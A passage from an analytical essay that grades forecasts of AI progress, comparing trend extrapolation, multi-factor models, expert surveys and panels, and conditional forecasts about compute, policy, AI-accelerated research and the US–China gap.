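The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration and because the surviving runs usually already have AI with very good research judgement. But those runs come from the far end of the original distribution, where the forecasters had little reason to get the details right. The dates also depend on the filter's conditions. Adding a requirement for a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes them later, because the remaining runs were speeding up less sharply.

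Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are revising too quickly. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that compute relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI, which is nearly a third of a twofold speed-up on a log scale. Tadepalli also doubts the very large gains that Anthropic's staff report, since a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The filtered forecast depends heavily on how much AI contributes, because many of the excluded slower runs would pass the filter if the contribution were smaller.

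Cotra's own views have moved even further than the group's. Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s in 2020 and had moved to 2040 by 2022. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though this is a conditional claim rather than a new median.

### What a trend line can't provide

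When a multi-factor model makes a wrong forecast, someone can look for the inputs that caused the error and correct them. Bio Anchors gave a bad date, but Crox could check its inputs one at a time, see that algorithmic progress was the main problem, and rerun a later version with better numbers. METR's seven-month line fell behind actual results, which showed that growth was faster than expected but not why.

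These models can also forecast events that have no past data, such as the arrival of an Automated Coder. A trend line can estimate when AI will reach a one-month time horizon, but someone still has to judge whether an AI with that horizon could replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Model makes that judgment explicit, so critics can challenge it. They have good reason to, since Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one.

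Multi-factor models differ most from trend extrapolations once AI does much of the research. Davidson's feedback term alone moved the Bio Anchors median by ten years. The AI Futures Model also simulates the period after the Superhuman AI Researcher, when AI speeds up research through its judgement about what to try next as well as its coding. Kwa's smaller model leaves that period out, and a line fitted to years with almost no automation cannot include it. If the feedback is strong, the line will be badly wrong, however well it fit past data.

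Since August, the AI Futures Model has also simulated the training of the leading AI system, so users can reduce the available compute and see how much later each milestone comes. Nobody has yet been able to score these estimated delays or any of the model's dates for automated research. The first chance to do so is close, because the filtered model's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027.

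## Surveys and tournaments: did human judgement beat the trend?

People who forecast AI without a formal model look at past results, then adjust for factors such as new training methods, companies' incentives, shortages of data or a sense that some task is harder than it looks. If those adjustments are informative, their forecasts should be more accurate than a trend line drawn through the same results.

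### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song or transcribing speech. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later. The survey had counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so Levermore looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years. The researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then. Levermore estimated that 10 were, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some were hard to judge.

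The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 in 32) would have scored about 0.22, so the researchers improved on that baseline by around 12%. When Levermore rescored the forecasts with all the waits made 1.5 times longer or shorter, the score rose to 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31. The researchers had the overall pace about right and knew something about which tasks would come first, although text generation and coding went faster than they expected and game playing and robotics went slower. Many of the tasks had no regular series of past scores, so they have no trend line to compare with the forecasts.

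The later surveys are less reassuring. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as earlier surveys. According to VentureBeat, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the survey as the largest of its kind, so the 13-year shift is unlikely to be sampling noise.

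The wording of the question also affected forecasts. In 2016, researchers who were asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 40 years ahead, while those who were asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

Their worst miss was in mathematics. In 2023 the median researcher expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Extrapolation would not have helped, because AI had never solved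 such a problem and there was no trend to extend.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the only one of these studies whose organisers scored people directly against a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments on world events. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

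Both groups were too slow on AI, and the superforecasters were slower. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average ignorance score is 3.7 for the superforecasters and 2.2 for the experts. The same people expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these scores.

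The Institute then compared the participants with two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

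The comparison combines AI questions with questions on energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores fit neither description, so the result is weak evidence of who would have won on AI questions alone.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

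A survey by the website AI Digest allows a closer comparison. Its 421 respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had seen the survey on X or in the site's newsletter, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI reviewed the results. In the table, the trend forecasts for the first three benchmarks come from Pimpale and colleagues, who published them in February 2025, weeks after the survey closed. The forecasts for the other two extrapolate from figures that were public while the survey was open.

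| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Trend line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | about 99% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $28 billion | $30.4 billion |
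| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | – | 0.625% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, human forecasts and trend extrapolations were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, though the trend was slightly closer both times. Some respondents explained their Cybench forecasts only by saying that the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating at all. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking skills would bring them more scrutiny, which was plausible but made the forecasts worse.

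Human judgement probably predicted the RE-Bench result better than the trend did. The model's score leaves out two tasks, and the trend forecast would have been closer only if the model had averaged below about 0.38 on them. The best model a year earlier had already averaged 0.6 over the full set.

FrontierMath is where judgement most clearly beat the trend. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Before that, there was only one score, which is too few to fit a line. A straight line in logits from the best model of mid-2024 through o3 would have reached about 99% by the end of 2025, because extending it assumes that one sudden jump was the normal pace. Respondents who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts than those before it, but were only slightly too high. The median forecast from before the announcement was below o3's score.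 Epoch AI's reviewer had personally expected well over 50%, and attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3.

### A trend the forecasters could have used

On the revenue question, however, the trend beat the median forecast. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* lists the figures that were public at the end of 2024. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was $1.3 billion in October 2023, $1.6 billion in December, $3.4 billion in June 2024 and $3.6 billion in August. An exponential trend fitted to these figures grows 3.7-fold a year and gives about $21.8 billion for December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate would bring it to $6.3 billion. With xAI left at $0.1 billion, the total is $28 billion, within 8% of the actual result. The actual result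 was nearly twice the median forecast.

Much of this is explained by the survey's outdated starting total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August instead of December. If the trend line is refitted as though the August figure were December's, its projection for 2025 falls from $28 billion to about $17 billion, almost what the respondents forecast. Many of them had multiplied the starting total by two or three. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting total of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

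For public concern about technology, a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than the median forecast. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major public issue within the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Respondents put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Most of that score comes from the weapons question, which AI Digest had earlier expected to leave unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

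Respondents could add 80% intervals. These contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The 81% is weak evidence of good calibration because it comes from just five outcomes. If everyone had given the same interval, coverage on each question would have been either 0% or 100%.

Big-picture views about AI made little difference to accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the gap could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st overall out of 413. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

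### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has put such questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

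In the first round the median expert forecast a best FrontierMath score of 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the latest figure the panel saw. Two points are a very thin basis for a line, and the choice of scale changes the answer completely:

| Forecast | End of 2025 | Mid-September 2026 |
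|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 39% (interpolated) |
| Straight line in percentage points | 34% | 50% |
| Straight line in logits | 77% | 98% |
| Result | 41% | 94% |

At the end of 2025 the experts were 10 points too low and the logit line was 36 points too high. By September 2026 the logit line was nearly right and the experts were far too low. The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. The line fitted in percentage points was a little more accurate than the experts both times. Refitting the logit line in August 2025, when the best score reached 29%, would have given forecasts of 63% for the end of the year and 95% for mid-September 2026.

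Panellists with high forecasts mostly cited recent progress or how quickly earlier benchmarks had saturated. Many with low forecasts departed from the trend because they thought there was too little good mathematical training data, the models' design was unsuited to advanced mathematics, or companies had no commercial reason to care. These were sensible factors for a multi-factor forecast to include, but they all pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction.

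AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the 2025 result, which was more accurate than the forecast the experts made at least five months later. This may be partly because the respondents were shown OpenAI's own score of 24% for o3, while the experts saw Epoch AI's lower measurements.

The panel's forecasts of hard programming problems fell behind even faster. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a round held in November and December 2025, in which the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed. A reader pointed out, however, that the set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one when the panel was asked, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Because each problem was worth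 nearly seven points, a trend line fitted to the scores would have meant little.

### The panel and the time horizon

The best match between judgement and a trend comes from the April and May 2026 survey round, described in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and participants forecast the longest one at the end of 2026. The next table compares their median forecasts with trend lines that start from 1.5 hours on 20 April. The 3.5-month doubling time for 2025 comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. All three growth rates were measured on 50% horizons, so the lines assume that 80% horizons grow equally fast.

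| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days (METR, 2019 to early 2025) | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (2025 only) | 7.9 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the long-run trend, which had already lagged behind actual progress for a year. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the 3-hour mark to April. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours in September implies an 80% horizon of roughly 8 hours, already more than twice the panel's medians, though METR's newer tasks make that conversion uncertain.

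Panellists forecast even slower progress in later years. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The long-run trend reaches 8 hours in September 2027. For both of the experts' forecasts to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen from about seven months in 2026 to well over two years afterwards.

### Todd's halfway forecasts

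Todd argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and joined LEAP that August. In October 2026, Todd scored the forecasts of several groups and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Results fell within the stated intervals for three of Todd's own formal forecasts, and two were far too low.

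| Question | Todd's forecast | Others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | mostly lower | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | mostly lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | about 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | interval included 5.7% | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

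The first row may overstate Todd's error. LEAP's FrontierMath questions were about scores on 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. If the 32% was Todd's answer for 1 January 2026, it was only about 8 points below the actual result of about 40%. Todd's other FrontierMath forecast, 97% in 2030, was clearly too slow, since models were within three points of it in September 2026.

Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. For the time horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives 2.6 doublings over 18 months and a four-month one gives 4.5, so a forecast halfway between them is about one doubling too low if the fast trend continues.

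Predicting the midpoint between the two trends wasn't necessarily bad reasoning, even if the faster trend turned out to be more accurate. For someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, the midpoint has an expected squared error of 0.9, compared with 1.9 for either trend. But the evidence available in early 2025 may have justified giving the faster trend more weight, since Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models.

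Todd's second mistake was to think in percentage points instead of using a logit scale, on which going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and thinks the later forecasts were better. The 6-hour forecast for the 80% horizon fits this, because it implies a doubling time of about four months.

It is uncertain whether company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. Taking 18 months would mean progress at a third of the forecast pace, well below the figures AI Futures Project gives for AI 2027. Leaders' public remarks are also less precise than forecasters' answers to dated questions, and nobody has scored the two groups on the same questions.

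On revenue, the trend again did better than the superforecasters. If revenue grew another 4.8-fold from $30.4 billion in late 2025, it would reach about $146 billion at the end of 2026. Even this trend was too low in July, when it implied around $70 billion and actual revenue was $100 billion. Todd's $225 billion is the only forecast in the table that might prove too high.

The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work looks too low as a share of work hours, but it may have overestimated growth. Murphy and colleagues showed panellists a starting value of 2% of US work hours, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about double that. Researchers later revised the starting value to 4.1%. If the observed 5.7% comes from the same revised series, use grew by about 40%, not the doubling the panel expected. There was only one past value, which is too few to fit a trend line.

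Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd judges that they were right. A forecast of no change would also have been right, so this shows good sense but not that they can beat the simplest baseline.

### How many separate surprises there were

People choose forecasting questions about topics in the news, which in AI are usually things that are improving quickly. These organisations wrote their questions before knowing the answers, which rules out the worst selection bias, choosing questions to fit the results. But questions that resolve within a year or two are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. LEAP's questions on self-driving taxis, electricity use and sales of AI-discovered drugs resolve in 2027 or later. Experts expect self-driving cars to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from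 about 0.3% in late 2024. They could easily be too optimistic, as participants in the 2022 tournament were about hydrogen.

The misses also share a cause, because reasoning models improved mathematics, programming and the time horizon together. A forecaster who underestimated these models was bound to be low on all three. AI Digest found that respondents' answers were mostly positively correlated across questions, so asking more people more questions about 2025 added less evidence than independent answers would have. The revenue surprise is partly separate, because revenue also depends on prices and on how many businesses buy.

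Eighteen months is a short test, but the older studies cover longer periods. Forecasts made in 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred over the following three years, before any of Todd's forecasts were due. The 2016 forecasts show no such bias over five and a half years, but Levermore scored them in early 2023. The researchers who made them also gave dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AI doing each task, and the dates that were ten or more years away are only now arriving.

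## Conditional forecasts: compute limits, policy, competition and AI-driven research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the causes of progress will keep changing as they have before. A conditional forecast instead specifies a path for one of those causes, such as compute, and estimates what would follow. Nobody can fully grade such a forecast unless the input roughly follows that path, so most conditional forecasts about AI remain ungraded. But researchers can already test some of the rules behind them against later results.

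### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if companies could no longer expand their compute so quickly. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. After a while, efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the rate at which experimental compute grows.
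3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, that rate determines the growth of effective compute, and so of the horizon.

With g for the yearly growth of a quantity's logarithm, this gives:

g(horizon) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g(compute)

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the multiple in step 2. Time horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues treat the whole factor in front of g(compute) as constant. Under this assumption, if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

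However, any two steady exponentials have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. The same difficulty made Moore's and Wright's laws hard to tell apart. To get evidence that doesn't depend on dates, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

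They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured those of the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation among 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, after allowing each model family and benchmark its own level. Correcting for inefficient training, much as Pimpale and colleagues had, raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

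This supports the direct effect of training compute, at least in two families. It can't test step 2, because the models in each family have the same algorithms. Yet by the researchers' own estimate, algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, which is about half of the growth in effective compute. The assumption about what drives that half changes the forecast considerably:

| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves |
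|---|---|
| Compute alone | 50% |
| Compute and researchers, with hiring unchanged | about 45% |
| Nothing that depends on compute | about 26% |

The first two figures come from the paper, and the third follows from its estimates. Those estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for algorithmic progress of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

For their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth holds up until about 2028 and then slows. How much this delays a milestone depends on how long after the slowdown the milestone was due. If growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate, then:

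delay = (date on the old trend − date of the slowdown) · (1/k − 1)

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate in mid-2027, so that each remaining year of progress takes three. Starting from METR's 207-day doubling time, the delays come out close to those in the paper:

| Milestone | Date on the old trend | Delay in the simplified case | Delay in the paper |
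|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | spring 2028 | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | mid-2029 | 4 years | 4 years |
| One month, 80% success | late 2030 | 6.6 years | 7 years |

The forecasts are also sensitive to the shape of the curve. The time horizons of the largest Llama and Qwen models level off slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved only from 95% to 97%, but the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

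The slowdown hasn't happened yet, so the predicted delays can't be checked. The proportional rule can be checked roughly, and the first year of results is evidence against it. METR's November update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, so horizons are growing about 1.9 times as fast as on the 207-day trend. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. For the rule to hold, that growth would have had to rise to between 14-fold and 21-fold a year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" exclude growth in training compute as the reason for faster progress at Anthropic. The rule covers all research compute, including experiments, so a surge in experiments could still explain part of the gap.

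If the faster pace continues, AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success before the projected slowdown begins, and the forecast four-year delay will disappear.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI itself does enough research to speed up progress without more compute. Their rule applies only while compute, not labour, limits how fast algorithms improve.

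The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

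The last column below gives the effect on a straight line. It assumes that the line was fitted before October 2025 and rises by 15 points a year on the AECI, the index of Anthropic's models:

| Estimate | Pace relative to before | Shortfall of the old line after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 14 points (8 to 27) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2 to 29 points |
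| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 6 points |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would be no surprise) | 15 points (5 to 30) |

A 14-point shortfall is about eleven months of progress at the old rate. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, so the interval is too narrow. The second row varies the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR found that most of those alternatives fit about equally well.

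The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and be a reason to doubt the doubling. Anthropic may instead tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would not cast doubt on the doubling.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump no longer explained the data. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could start working with it.

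A faster but steady pace is easy for a simple extrapolation to handle, because a forecaster only has to refit the line. It fails if the faster pace makes the next speed-up come sooner. Suppose Anthropic's progress in October 2026 was running at 30 points a year. Here are three invented paths from there:

| What happens next | Gain by April 2027 | Gain by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace drops back to 15 points a year | 8 points | 15 points |
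| The pace stays at 30 | 15 points | 30 points |
| The pace doubles again over the year | 18 points | 43 points |

After six months, the last two paths differ by only 3 points, a gap that two or three unusual models could produce. After a year they differ by 13 points, so the data should be enough to tell them apart by late 2027, provided the benchmarks haven't saturated first. Bot Mutiny notes that METR already describes Anthropic's benchmarks as increasingly saturated.

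METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If so, labour limits progress, and AI is now supplying some of that labour. Cotra estimated how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of progress. If algorithms and training compute each normally contribute half of progress, doubling the pace without extra compute growth requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for improving algorithms, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times the labour at the start, and perhaps 10 times by now because each further improvement is harder to find.

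Anthropic's employees gave a similar average, about 12 times, in informal polls answered with emoji reactions. But the agreement is weak support, because the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would take only about 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 would take 25 times.

Expectations for 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether modelling AI-driven research improved forecasts. A line that continued the old pace implied no speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's estimate, and their model had given that less than a 4% chance. By that estimate, the forecasters who modelled AI-driven research got the direction right but the size wrong. Measured in doublings, the middle of Greenblatt's range missed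 by about 0.5 and the unchanged line by about 0.8. If the true overall figure is at the bottom of METR's range, however, AI's share of it is about 1.2 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A multi-factor forecast needs these inputs. Outsiders can still extrapolate from the published scores, but they can't check most of the causes behind the trend.

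Public information also came late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

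### Policy: later releases or slower progress

A government can delay the release of a finished model or make it harder to build the next one, and the two have different effects on a trend. If every model comes out a time D after it is ready, the public frontier follows:

y(t) = a + b(t − D)

A one-time delay of length D lowers the trend line by b·D, where b is the line's slope, and leaves the slope unchanged. A policy that restricts compute or research lowers b, so the error in the old trend line grows each year. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a 30-day delay lowers the forecast by 1.2 points and a 90-day delay by 3.5. Cutting growth from 14 to 12 points a year lowers it by 2 points after one year and 10 after five.

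The events of June 2026 mostly concerned release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the dates:

- On 2 June, an executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days.
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred people who weren't US nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later.
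- On 26 June, Anthropic said that selected US companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, the department lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the suspension became global because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale. The suspension kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days. At the recent rate, the frontier gains about 0.7 ECI points in that time, and individual models scatter around the trend by more than that. The suspension did not change the measured frontier, because Fable 5 had already come out and set its record. In mid-September the frontier was still on its earlier trend.

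This fits Chatham House's view that restrictions just before release don't slow development, though one short episode can't prove it. A longer order might have slowed research, because this one also applied to foreign employees of US companies. If researchers now depend on AI for much of their work, taking away their best model could slow progress.

For the same reason, a forecaster has to decide whether to predict progress in publicly released models or in models available inside companies. A public release date includes any delay from testing or politics, whereas METR's date of internal availability excludes it. A rule that kept models inside companies for six months would make public progress look slower at first, even if capability kept rising at the old rate.

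Chip export rules are more likely to affect capability, since they reduce the compute available for training and experiments. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a country whose compute growth halved would progress at half its former pace. If it had been keeping up with the frontier, it would fall another six months behind each year. That effect is large enough to measure, but forecasters can't tell from the text of an export rule how much compute will change. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in late 2025, and that Beijing then reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases. A forecaster who correctly predicted the American decision could still have got the number of chips wrong.

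Policy inputs can be hard even to observe. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the US government has not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. The condition for including a variable depends on the errors in the forecast of the input and in the estimate of its effect, and for policy both are large. There seems to be no scored comparison of AI capability forecasts with and without a policy term.

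### Competition and the gap between countries

Competition could affect frontier progress because rivals copy each other's methods and spend more to keep up. It also determines who is at the frontier, which is easier to measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

AI 2027's estimate of six months is the closest thing to a graded forecast of this gap. It was only a month off, but assuming that the gap would stay near its average would have worked about as well. The measurements are too imprecise for finer grading. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a gap of about six months at 14 points a year. The stated intervals for the two scores were each 6 to 8 points wide, so if their errors are independent, the gap could easily be four months longer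 or shorter.

Other measures give different results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The two figures needn't conflict, because people may hardly notice a difference that takes a developer months to close. The 2.7% appears to refer to Chatbot Arena ratings, which have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. If the top rating was around 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time.

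Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how it is measured. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a prediction that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. It treats the question as open and says the lab would have to stay in first place long enough to change how the market sees it. The Stanford report says that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. A grader could count a similar episode as a success or a failure, depending on how they interpret "long enough".

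Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek that the gap between American and Chinese models may be widening, since American companies keep many of their models private while Chinese companies release theirs. A comparison of public models would miss any such widening.

AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to have expensive, inferior chips in 2027 and 2028 because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up. It is too early to check this forecast. There seem to be no scored forecasts of the gaps between leading American companies.

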